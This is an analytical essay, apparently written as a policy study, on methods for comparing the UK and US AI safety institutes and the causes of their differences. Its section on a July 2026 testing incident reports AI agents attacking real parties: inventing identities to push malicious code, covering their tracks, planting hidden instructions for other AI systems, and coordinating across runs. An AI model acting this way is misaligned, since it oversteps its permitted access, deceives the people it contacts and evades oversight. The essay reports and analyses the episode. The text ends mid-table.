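# Comparing national AI safety institutes: how to tell what causes their differences in performance

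## What the institutes do, and why judging them is hard

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and about a dozen governments have since set up something similar. Officials and commentators compare these bodies freely, and governments that want their own institute use the comparisons to find a model to copy. The comparisons are useful for this only if they show why one institute did better than another. That is unusually difficult to show, partly because there are so few institutes and partly because their main purpose is to keep certain things from happening.

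### How the institutes arose and how they differ

The institutes' main activity is evaluation, in which staff give an AI model a range of tasks and record what it can do. The early British evaluations tested whether a model could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out long sequences of actions by itself, and whether users could get round its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, traced this type of institute to a British taskforce of April 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Japan followed in February 2024. The British, American and Japanese institutes all had technical staff inside government, a remit limited to the safety of advanced models, and no regulatory power. They also did research, helped to develop standards, and worked with companies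 and other governments.

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to a research centre founded in 2022, and the European Union gave it to the AI Office, a new body whose first job was to enforce the EU's AI Act. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement on cooperation in AI safety science. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a survey by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, records that Germany and Italy signed but did not become founding members of the Network, while Kenya became a member without having signed. The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the time, Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would set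 up an institute, so membership has never guaranteed that a country has a working one.

Several of the names have changed. In February 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, which BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* describes as a sign of a sharper focus on national security. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) announced that it would remain part of NIST. By October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is that an executive order of 29 September, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term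 "Artificial Intelligence". After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reported. Here, "the UK institute" and "the US institute" refer to each body under all its names.

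The institutes have similar names but are rather different kinds of bodies. The grouping below is rough, and its information about their hosts and early work comes from Araujo and colleagues and from CSIS.

| Body | Host | Nearest kind | Early work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Laboratory | Published model tests; Inspect, an open testing toolkit |
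| US institute | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Standards office that also tests | Draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models |
| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Coordinator | A crosswalk between Japanese business guidelines and NIST's risk framework |
| Singapore's institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Research centre | Project Moonshot, a testing toolkit |
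| EU AI Office | European Commission | Regulator | Codes of practice under the AI Act |

Some institutes do several jobs. The UK institute, for example, also gives grants to outside researchers. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would use evaluations made by other institutes. A difference in the number of model tests the two publish would therefore reflect their different jobs more than how well they do them.

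### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Discussions of performance often confuse inputs, outputs and outcomes. These need to be kept separate because an institute can have ample resources and produce little, or produce a lot without changing anything. Inputs are an institute's resources, such as money, staff and legal powers. Outputs are what it produces, such as tests, reports and software tools. Outcomes are what changes in the world because of it. They range from the immediate, such as a company repairing a safeguard after a government test, to the distant, such as an attack that never takes place.

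The institutes do not all aim at the same outcomes. The UK institute's mission is to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI (Variengien and Martinet, 2024, *AI Safety Institutes*, OECD AI policy blog). The US institute's mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes evaluating "adversary" systems, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Ranking the two by the number of safeguards repaired would judge the US institute on only one part of its mandate.

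Outputs are the easiest of the three to count, at least while they are public, so people are tempted to use them as a substitute for outcomes. The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained in *Bureaucracy* (1989) why this happens in some agencies and not in others. He sorted agencies into four types by whether managers can observe what staff do from day to day (which he called "outputs", a slightly broader category than published work) and whether they can observe the results.

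- In a *production* agency both are visible. A tax office can see its clerks process returns and can count the money that comes in.
- In a *craft* agency the results are visible and the work is not. An army at war is Wilson's example: headquarters cannot watch every platoon, but it soon learns who holds the ground.
- In a *procedural* agency the work is visible and the results are not. The same army in peacetime can count its drills, and nobody knows whether they would win a war.
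- In a *coping* agency neither is visible, as in a school, where the head seldom sees the lessons and cannot easily tell what the pupils owe to them.

Wilson's scheme long predates AI institutes, so applying it to them extends it. A testing institute is closest to the procedural type. Its director can see that the staff ran the cyber tests in March and sent the company a report in April, but cannot observe any benefit, because that would be an attack that did not occur.

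Suppose an institute finds a way around a model's safeguards and tells the developer, who closes the gap before release. A year later, nobody has used the model to do the harm in question. Perhaps a criminal would otherwise have found the same gap. Perhaps nobody would have looked for it, the developer's own team would have found it a week later, or the criminal switched to a different model. The public record is the same in all four cases, but the institute deserves full credit only in the first. An institute can also get too little credit. If a serious attack happens, everyone can see it, and critics may blame an institute that prevented three others.

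Tests that find nothing are also hard to interpret, which pushes the institutes some way towards Wilson's coping type. The model may be harmless, or the test may have been too weak to bring out what the model can do. An outsider who reads only the result cannot tell which, and the director may not be able to either. It is natural, then, to fall back on procedure. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK institute, AISI, describes the Network's first guidance document, which covers how to define the aim of a test, how to draw out a model's full ability, and what logs to keep. This guidance helps a reader judge whether someone carried out a test well, but not whether the test did any good.

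The public part of an institute's work can shrink. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the US institute had stopped publishing its research, although NIST was still inviting comments on draft guidance under the CAISSI name. When an agency tests in private, observers outside government can see neither its outputs nor its outcomes.

### What it means for one thing to cause another

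A comparison limited to outputs, which can at least be counted, still has to explain why they differ. Suppose institute A has a budget of 60 million a year and publishes 30 reports, while institute B has 6 million and publishes 3. The obvious conclusion is that A publishes more because it has more money.

To say that money caused the difference is to say something about a situation that never arose, namely what A would have published with B's budget. This is the counterfactual: what would have happened had the supposed cause been absent. Let it be 12 reports, because A has other advantages besides money. The gap between the two institutes then splits into two parts:

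30 − 3 = (30 − 12) + (12 − 3)

The first bracket, 18 reports, is the effect of the money on A. The second, 9 reports, is the difference that would have remained on equal budgets. An observer sees only the total of 27 and cannot divide it using the two published lists, because the 12 is the number of reports A would have published on B's budget, which A never had. Every method for finding causes is a way of making a defensible guess at that missing number from B, from A's own past, or from evidence of how A produced its reports.

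The second bracket is there because of confounds, which are factors that vary together with the supposed cause and could themselves explain the difference. The clearest candidate here is access, meaning an institute's ability to test a company's model, especially before release. If the leaders of A's country care about AI, they may fund A and also persuade companies to let it test their models. A's reports might then be due more to the access than to the budget. Something like this is quite plausible in the real cases. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 survey by the think tank the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), attributed the UK institute's quick start to strong support from the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak. It also called the institute the most generously funded of all. Sunak's support could explain both the funding and the speed.

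An institute's good work may be the cause of its access rather than the result. Some companies told CFG that they chose to work with the UK institute because its work was the best, not because it was first. CFG called this evidence anecdotal, and companies have reasons to flatter a government body they deal with, but it is still a reason not to assume that access leads to good work.

The Network has only ten members, which makes it hard to separate the effects of their different features. With thousands of institutes, one could compare those with equal access and unequal budgets, and average out their other differences. With ten, four yes-or-no features (new or adapted body, large or small budget, early access or none, legal powers or none) already make sixteen possible combinations, so most combinations have one example or none. Comparing only two institutes is harder still, because any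 difference between them could explain the result equally well. The ten are also not independent cases, since several governments copied the British design.

### What the existing comparisons establish

Four surveys from the second half of 2024 are still the obvious starting point for comparing the institutes, although the names and budgets in them are dated. They cover well which ministry each institute sits in, what it says it will do, and whether it can compel a company. CSIS listed nine functions, from technical research to encouraging innovation, and found that most members planned to concentrate on the same seven. Only the EU's member of the Network had a regulatory role. CSIS built its list from public statements, so it shows what the institutes intended to do more than how they performed.

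Even the institutes' inputs are hard to compare. CSIS saw "strong similarities in funding and staff size" among the established institutes, with annual budgets around $10 million and 20 to 30 staff, and treated the UK institute as an outlier at about £50 million a year. Two months earlier, CFG had made funding disparities one of its key findings. The two were looking at largely the same institutes, so their descriptions differ mostly in emphasis. But the figures also disagree. Araujo and colleagues gave the UK institute £100 million until 2030, which is less than £20 million a year and well under half the CSIS figure. Anyone relating output to funding would first have to resolve that discrepancy.

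The surveys are mostly careful about causes. Araujo and colleagues said that why the institutes emerged was "beyond the scope" of their brief, and CFG wrote that the Network was so young that "assessing outcomes is challenging". The surveys still suggest some causes, and the most instructive suggestion is CFG's about speed. CFG observed that institutes built from scratch appeared to move faster than those that grew out of existing bodies, and suggested that new institutions may offer more flexibility and speed. Within 81 days of its start, the British taskforce had published a progress report and recruited well-known researchers. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, as its head of AI safety on day 74. After more than 104 days, the EU AI Office still had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist.

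That may be right, but the comparison doesn't show it. Unlike the other two, the AI Office had a law to enforce, and it received the duties of a safety institute only after its creation. Either fact could slow the hiring of a safety chief, regardless of the institution's age. CFG's own survey also includes cases that don't fit the explanation well. Singapore adapted an existing body and had already tested a frontier model for weaknesses, while Japan and the United States built new ones and moved more slowly than Britain. The result also depends on the starting date. CFG counted from the announcement of senior leaders. It found that counting from the first funding and announcement would put the AI Office a further 40 days behind the US institute and a further 80 behind the British one.

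Araujo and colleagues suggested that belonging to government had probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, and that lacking regulatory powers had spared them political trouble. But all three first-wave institutes belonged to government and none had regulatory powers, so neither feature can explain differences between them. Testing the first claim would require comparing the institutes with the non-profit testers that were already at work before the institutes existed. For the second claim, the comparison would be with the EU AI Office, which has regulatory powers but is also unusual in other ways.

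Variengien and Martinet came closest to naming a mechanism. They pointed out that institutes differ in mandate, technical capacity and kind of access. A tester may only be able to send questions to a finished model, or may be able to examine its inner workings or try a version from before the developer's final tuning. They argued that this difference would affect how good an evaluation can be. The hypothesis is sensible and could be checked by following the same institute through tests with shallow and with deep access, though their post does not attempt this.

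Two established methods of case research were designed for this kind of problem. In structured focused comparison, researchers ask the same theory-based questions about every case and compare only the answers. In process tracing, they take a single case and test rival explanations of it against evidence about the steps between cause and result. CFG's survey partly follows the first method, since it examined each institute under the same headings, including founding history, parent body and stated goals. But the headings are descriptive and aren't based on a theory of what makes an institute effective. None of the four surveys uses process tracing. We know of no published study that applies either method to the institutes, though one may exist.

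## The British and American institutes compared question by question

The British and American institutes are well suited to structured focused comparison because their governments announced them in the same month and gave neither the power to compel companies to do anything. Three years later, the British institute had about eight times the budget of the American one and was still publishing its work, while the American institute had stopped publishing. Comparing them question by question cannot establish which of their differences is responsible for this divergence, but it does rule out some plausible-sounding explanations.

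### What "structured" and "focused" mean

The political scientist Alexander George described the method in a 1979 essay. According to *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison* (George and Bennett 2005), it grew out of disappointment with the many case studies of foreign policy that scholars wrote after the Second World War. Individual studies were often instructive, but their findings never accumulated, because each author asked whatever questions the case suggested or the available records could settle. George wanted studies of deterrence and similar problems that later researchers could compare. He also wanted to discourage officials from relying on a single historical analogy in a new crisis. Governments that look at Britain's institute and decide to build one like it are relying on that kind of analogy.

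A comparison is *structured* when the researcher writes general questions that reflect the research objective and asks the same ones of every case. It is *focused* when it deals only with the aspects of each case that are relevant to the theory. George and Bennett's example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which scholars have studied as an instance of deterrence, of crisis management and of the influence of personality on decisions. Each kind of study needs different facts about the same events. Similarly, someone who wants to know why an institute can test unreleased models may leave out its work on technical standards, even if that work occupies half the staff.

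The comparison needs both standard questions and a theory behind them. Standard questions without a theory produce a completed form but no explanation, which is roughly what happened with the surveys of 2024. Without standard questions, a researcher with a theory can look for funding problems in one country and political problems in the other, find both, and conclude that money explains one case and politics the other, without having checked for political problems in the first or funding problems in the second.

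Consistency is hardest to maintain when several people do the work. George and Bennett contrast two collaborative books. For a 1966 volume on political oppositions in Western democracies, Robert Dahl let distinguished country specialists choose their own approaches, and had to synthesize their findings himself afterward. Michael Krepon and Dan Caldwell, who edited a study of how the US Senate ratifies arms control treaties, monitored their authors and intervened when someone departed from the guidelines. A comparison of all ten members of the Network, with a local expert writing on each, would need editors who supervise the work as Krepon and Caldwell did.

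### From a research objective to standard questions

George and Bennett divide the design of a study into five tasks. They wrote about wars and treaties, so the application to AI institutes below is new, as are the table and the later inferences from it.

1. *State the objective.* The researcher says what the puzzle is and what the cases are cases of. Here the puzzle is why two institutes that began together came to differ in their access to models and in what they publish. The cases are government bodies that test advanced models but cannot legally demand them, which leaves out the EU AI Office.
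2. *Specify the variables.* Anyone studying how wars end must decide whether "end" means a cease-fire or a settlement of the dispute. "Performance" is just as vague. The comparison here has two outcomes, testing before release and publication of tests. The supposed causes are legal powers, money and staff, position within government, and stability of leadership.
3. *Choose the cases.* They should serve the objective, and it is not enough that they are interesting or well documented. The British and American institutes do serve it, though convenience played a part too, since both have left a longer public record than most.
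4. *Decide how to describe variation.* George and Richard Smoke found that sorting attempts at deterrence into successes and failures taught them little, because there were several kinds of failure with different explanations. For an institute, "has a director" similarly hides the difference between a permanent head, an interim one, and the head of another body doing two jobs.
5. *Write the questions.* They must be general enough to fit every case. "Did the White House tell the institute to stop publishing?" fits one country. "Who can stop the institute from publishing, and has anyone done so?" fits both.

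The questions are based on what an institute needs to publish a test, which is a model, people and computers to test it with, and permission to release the result. An institute gets the model through legal powers or company goodwill, and pays for the people and computers from its budget. Permission depends on the host department and on whoever runs the institute. The question about disclosed errors is instead meant to check whether the public record is a fair measure of either institute.

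The table has three periods. The second starts just after a new American administration took office in January 2025. It also includes the British institute's change of name and the security focus behind it. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, wrote to Parliament that this focus covers fraud and child sexual abuse as well as weapons and cyber-attacks. The third period starts in June 2026. On 26 June, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports that someone had directed the American institute to stop publishing its findings. A dash marks an answer not yet found.

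| Question | Institute | Founding to January 2025 | February 2025 to May 2026 | June 2026 to now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it compel companies? | UK | No | No | No |
| | US | No | No | No |
| Annual budget | UK | About £50m (CSIS estimate) | £66m | £60m planned |
| | US | Around $10m | – | $10m |
| Staff | UK | – | Over 100 technical | Over 100 technical |
| | US | Roughly 20–30 | – | Some departures |
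| Host and reporting line | UK | Science department | Science department | Cabinet Office, announced July 2026 |
| | US | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Same; two White House officials invited to co-manage | Same formally; informal reporting to the White House |
| Tests before release? | UK | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a 17-day interruption |
| | US | Yes | – | US agencies review new models |
| Publishes tests? | UK | Yes | Yes | Yes |
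| | US | Yes | Yes | No |
| Head | UK | – | Interim director by early 2026 | – |
| | US | – | One choice dropped, another appointed, April 2026 | Resigned July 2026; NIST's director is acting head |
| Errors disclosed | UK | None known | None known | Agents acted on the live internet |
| | US | None known | None known | None known |

### The evidence behind the answers

The two institutes have had similar legal powers throughout. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute relies on the goodwill of companies and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough, after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models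 (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). American arrangements are voluntary too. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, companies agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the institute, and in September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

According to the same story, the American budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one. Official British figures are consistent with that ratio. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) allotted the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029–30, or about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. These figures are also much closer to CSIS's estimate for 2024 than to the lower one from Araujo and colleagues.

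An eightfold difference in budget does not mean an eightfold difference in testing capacity. DSIT (2026) reported that the British institute had just over 100 technical staff. Its £66 million budget comes to about £660,000 for each of them, far more than a civil servant earns, so much of the money must go on computing, grants to outside researchers and other staff. A fair comparison of testing capacity would subtract the grants from the British figure and add whatever help the American institute gets from the rest of NIST and from other agencies, but there are no public figures that allow this calculation.

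Both bodies have moved closer to the head of government. DSIT hosted the UK institute until the summer of 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places it in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside a new AI taskforce. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* quotes the peer Lionel Tarassenko, who feared the upheaval would take twelve months, or "three generations of frontier AI models".

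The American move was less formal. In about April 2026, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the institute, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed. In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, although the institute still belonged to the Commerce Department.

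Access is harder to score, because a yes may mean anything from a few days with a finished model to weeks with its safeguards removed. The UK institute's access is fairly well documented. According to DSIT's annual report, the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release. Both are the government's accounts of its own institute. In September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had reviewed them, and access returned after 17 days.

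The American institute lost two directors in 2026, if Collin Burns is counted as one. The Commerce Department picked Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, in April. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that the department chose someone else while Burns was still being brought on board. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign, and the Associated Press wrote that the director "was hired and then fired within days". His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then worked at MITRE, a research nonprofit. In July the department confirmed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall was resigning after three months. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* calls this the second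 leadership change in three months and names Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, as acting head.

George and Bennett want researchers to publish their criteria for scoring a case, and the Burns case shows why. If "director lost" covers only people who had taken up the post, a coder would count one loss using Mitchell's account and two using the Associated Press's. The British answer has a different weakness. The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* lists Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director in early 2026. The UK institute therefore lacked a permanent head for at least part of the period when American turnover was in the news.

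### Why the pair cannot isolate a cause

The usual way to infer a cause from a table like this goes back to John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). In his *method of difference*, the researcher compares two instances that are alike in every circumstance except one. If the result occurs in only one instance, the circumstance in which they differ is the cause, or an indispensable part of it. In the *method of agreement*, the researcher compares instances that share the result and only one circumstance. George and Bennett give the example that if teenagers are difficult in both tribal and postindustrial societies, their stage of development is a likelier reason than their society or upbringing.

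Most-similar comparison applies the method of difference to countries and organisations. The British and American institutes look well suited to it because they share a starting date, a basic design and a lack of legal powers, and deal with the same few companies. In late 2026, only one of them published its tests. To identify the cause, the method requires that the institutes differ in only one other circumstance, but they differ in at least four.

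- *Budget.* The British one is about eight times as large.
- *Politics.* The American institute passed in 2025 to an administration that, in the account of Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, gave its mission a new emphasis on national security, innovation and competitiveness. The UK institute has also served several prime ministers, but all of them kept its testing role.
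- *Pay rules.* Each body hires under its own country's civil service rules. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with bringing top technical people into government despite salaries below those of the private sector. The AI Security Institute itself advertises "a unique structure within the government" that lets it operate like a startup.
- *Closeness to the companies.* OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American. The US government is their home regulator and a large customer, and OpenAI has publicly urged policymakers to give the American institute more money and support. Britain has much less to offer or threaten.

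These factors also influence one another. An administration that wants little to do with testing may give the institute a small budget, deter good candidates for director and discourage publication. The small budget would then coincide with the lack of publications without causing it. A government whose country is home to the companies may also see less need for a well-funded institute, because it can get information from them in other ways.

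Jason Seawright made the difficulty precise in an article on such comparisons, *Beyond Mill* (2018). Call the case with the supposed cause case 1 and the case without it case 2. The effect of the cause on case 1 is

Y₁(with) − Y₁(without)

where Y₁(without) is the counterfactual, which nobody can observe. A two-case comparison puts case 2 in its place and computes

Y₁(with) − Y₂(without)

The two expressions are equal only if Y₂(without) = Y₁(without), meaning that both cases would have had the same result without the cause. In the earlier invented example, A would have published 12 reports on B's budget, but B published only 3, so using B's result in place of A's credits the money with 27 reports instead of 18.

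Seawright considers what might justify the assumption. The cases might be identical in everything that matters, which is sometimes possible with two chemical samples but never with two governments. Or their other differences might cancel out, but confirming that would require knowing the size of every other effect. He suspects that most researchers rely informally on a weaker idea, that the other differences are too small to matter much. This persuades only readers who already believe that the chosen cause is the main one. Someone who thinks politics matters more than money will reasonably be unconvinced by a comparison of the British and American budgets.

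Seawright's own example is a pair of conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard. Koch was much more open about his politics, perhaps because his companies sell mostly to other businesses, while Menard's fortune comes from a chain of shops that customers could boycott. But the two men also differed in family background, home town, social circle and philanthropy. Seawright adds that even identical twins living in the same building would have different friends and different information. It seems fair to require that the two cases match in everything except the factor being studied, and if it is, no pair of national institutes will ever meet that standard.

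### What the comparison can still rule out

Comparison is still useful, and Seawright does not argue for abandoning it. Comparing cases sharpens concepts and measures, as it did here when counting directors proved difficult, and it suggests conditions under which a cause might operate. It can also refute strong claims. George and Bennett note that a single case can show that a factor is not necessary for a result, because the result occurred without it, or not sufficient, because the factor was present and the result did not occur.

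Both institutes tested models before release in 2024, although the American one had only around $10 million a year and neither could compel a company to give access. So early access required neither a large budget nor legal powers. Germany or any other country planning an institute can rely on this, but only for access of some kind. The comparison does not show whether more money buys deeper access or better tests. The companies are also American, which may have given the American institute a substitute for money that other countries lack.

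Lack of money alone does not explain why the American institute stopped publishing tests, because it published them in 2024 on roughly the budget it has now. Money might still contribute, for instance if testing has become more expensive and $10 million buys less of it.

The empty director's post is an even weaker explanation. On 26 June, Senator Budd was already asking about the reported order to stop publishing, and Fall was still in office. Fall did not resign until July, so the resulting vacancy cannot have caused the order. Instability at the top remains a possible cause, because the failed appointment in April came before the order.

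Moving closer to the centre of government may better explain why the American institute went quiet, since this happened after White House officials began helping to run it, but the British case suggests that such a move is not enough on its own to stop an institute from publishing. The British government announced in July 2026 that its institute would move to the prime minister's own office, and within about two weeks the institute published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes. This evidence is a little weak, because the transfer had only just been announced and the new managers may not have had time to interfere. What the institute publishes over the next year will be better evidence.

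These arguments can refute only claims that something always or never happens. Most people who say that money matters mean that it makes an institute more likely to perform well, and comparing two institutes can neither confirm nor refute that.

### The July 2026 incident and visibility bias

In the last row of the table, the UK institute looks more careless than the American one because it has disclosed a serious error and the American institute has disclosed none.

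The error arose in a test of hacking ability. The institute uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks in which an AI agent must, for example, find a protected piece of data. In July 2026 staff were comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. They gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyber-attacks, in order to measure the most the models could do. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations.

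Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs between them. These rates are less reliable than they look, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. That agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

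In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run them, and tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them. The institute found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

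The behaviour began on 25 July. On the 28th the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. According to the report, nobody had told the agents to keep off the live internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task couldn't be solved within the rules, although agents with correct instructions misbehaved as well. The institute did not monitor the test as it ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It has since promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. It is also reviewing past tests for similar behaviour, and plans an outside review by METR, a nonprofit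 that evaluates AI models.

Reactions were mixed. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* described the episode as one in a series of similar failures. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. Wählisch credited the institute with not hiding the episode and saw it as a chance for other organisations to learn.

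Suppose now that someone ranks the institutes by known errors. The number of errors the public can see is roughly

visible errors = tests run × error rate × share noticed × share published

Visibility bias makes an institute that reports its failures look worse than one that publishes nothing. In an invented example, institute A runs 200 tests, makes a serious error in 1% of them, notices 90% of its errors and publishes every one it notices, so the public sees 1.8 errors on average. Institute B runs 50 tests, makes a serious error in 8% of them, notices half of its errors and publishes none. The public sees none of B's 4 errors, even though its error rate is eight times A's.

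The number of tests matters here as well as the willingness to publish, because an institute that tests many models has more chances to make mistakes. The July error was possible only because the companies trusted the UK institute with models whose filters it could switch off, so it partly reflects the deep access that would count as a strength elsewhere in the table.

The bias can also make an open institute look better, because it publishes its successes too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities, citing the annual report of the department that ran it. That report also describes the institute as the world's leading government body of its kind. Since the American institute stopped publishing, it has had no comparable way to show what it may have found.

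Researchers can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. One way is to count only errors that outsiders could discover. A maintainer on GitHub, where the project was hosted, saw the malicious code before the institute disclosed it. A similar American accident might well have come to light too, so the lack of a known one is weak evidence that none happened. But the faulty prompt is public knowledge only because the institute admitted it, and for errors of that sort, the American "none known" is no evidence that none happened. Another way is to compare the rules on whether an institute has to report its accidents, to whom, and who reviews them.

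### Are three periods three cases?

Dividing each institute's history into three periods gives six columns of answers instead of two, but the six are not independent cases. The UK institute had many of the same staff, tools and company relationships in 2026 as in 2025, so its access in the later period largely continued from the earlier one. The two institutes also affect each other. They tested models together, and an American request interrupted British access.

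Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this loss of information. If n observations come in groups of m, and observations within a group have correlation r, they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent observations. Here n is 6 and m is 3. With an illustrative correlation of 0.8, the six cells are worth 6 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.3 cases, and with a correlation of 1 they are worth exactly 2. The formula does not even allow for the influence of the two institutes on each other.

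The choice of dates can also be criticized. The third period begins in June 2026 because reports of the American order emerged then. Anyone who starts a period when the result changed will probably find something else that changed around the same time, especially in a year as busy as 2026.

Comparing periods helps hold other factors constant, but the periods should not be counted as cases. Between 2024 and 2026 the American institute stayed in the same country, under the same civil service law, and dealt with much the same companies, so none of these can explain why it published in one year and not in the other. Both institutes also faced rapidly improving models over the same months, so if more dangerous models were enough to make a government stop publishing tests, the UK institute should have stopped too. George and Bennett say a before-and-after comparison is often the strongest available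 version of the most-similar design, because a country resembles its own past more than it resembles any other country.

George and Bennett also say this method is weak when the cause only makes the result more or less likely, when the researcher has left out an important factor, or when other important factors change at the same time. The last condition fits the American institute well. Between the first period and the third, it came under a new administration, received a new mission, changed its name twice, had several heads and gained a connection to the White House. George and Bennett recommend tracing the steps by which each of these changes could have led to the result, and looking for evidence that the steps took place.

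## Why the American institute stopped publishing

In early June 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly told the US institute to stop publishing reports on its tests of leading AI models. The public evidence shows fairly well how this happened. Other agencies took charge of reviewing those models, under rules that the White House keeps confidential. The evidence also suggests that the loss of staff and leaders is a poor explanation. But it doesn't show whether the officials mainly wanted to protect national security or to control awkward findings, and several clues that seem relevant to this question are very weak evidence.

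### Process tracing and Van Evera's tests

In process tracing, the researcher works out what steps would connect each suspected cause to the result, then looks for evidence of those steps. George and Bennett illustrate this with a row of fifty dominoes behind a screen that hides all but the first and the last. Both have fallen. The first may have knocked down the rest, or somebody may have bumped the table, and the only way to find out is to look behind the screen. Comparing the American institute with the British one is like looking only at the end dominoes. To trace the process, the researcher would try to find out who told the American institute to stop publishing, when, and what they were worried about.

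Traces differ a great deal in what they can prove. In his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted them by how certain they are to appear if the explanation is true and how unlikely they are to appear if it is false. This gives four kinds of test, and he illustrated most of them with crimes.

- A *hoop test* looks for something that must be there if the explanation is true. A murder suspect has to have been in the state on the day of the murder. If he was elsewhere he is innocent, but if he was there, so were millions of others.
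- A *smoking-gun test* looks for something that would hardly ever be there unless the explanation were true. A witness who saw the suspect holding a smoking gun just after the shot nearly proves his guilt. The lack of such a witness does little to clear him.
- A *doubly decisive test* does both jobs. A bank camera that films the robbers' faces convicts them and clears everyone else.
- A *straw-in-the-wind test* does neither. If the suspect had quarrelled with the victim, that counts slightly against him.

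Andrew Bennett, George's co-author, later connected these tests to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For two rival explanations, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable one explanation seemed than the other before the clue was found. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the clue if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the second is true. Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs showed in *Mixing Methods* (2015) that Van Evera's tests correspond to different regions of a square whose axes are these two probabilities, with no sharp boundaries between them. The table below gives an illustrative example of each test for someone who initially thinks an explanation is 50% likely.

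| Test | Chance of the clue if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after finding the clue | Belief after looking and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
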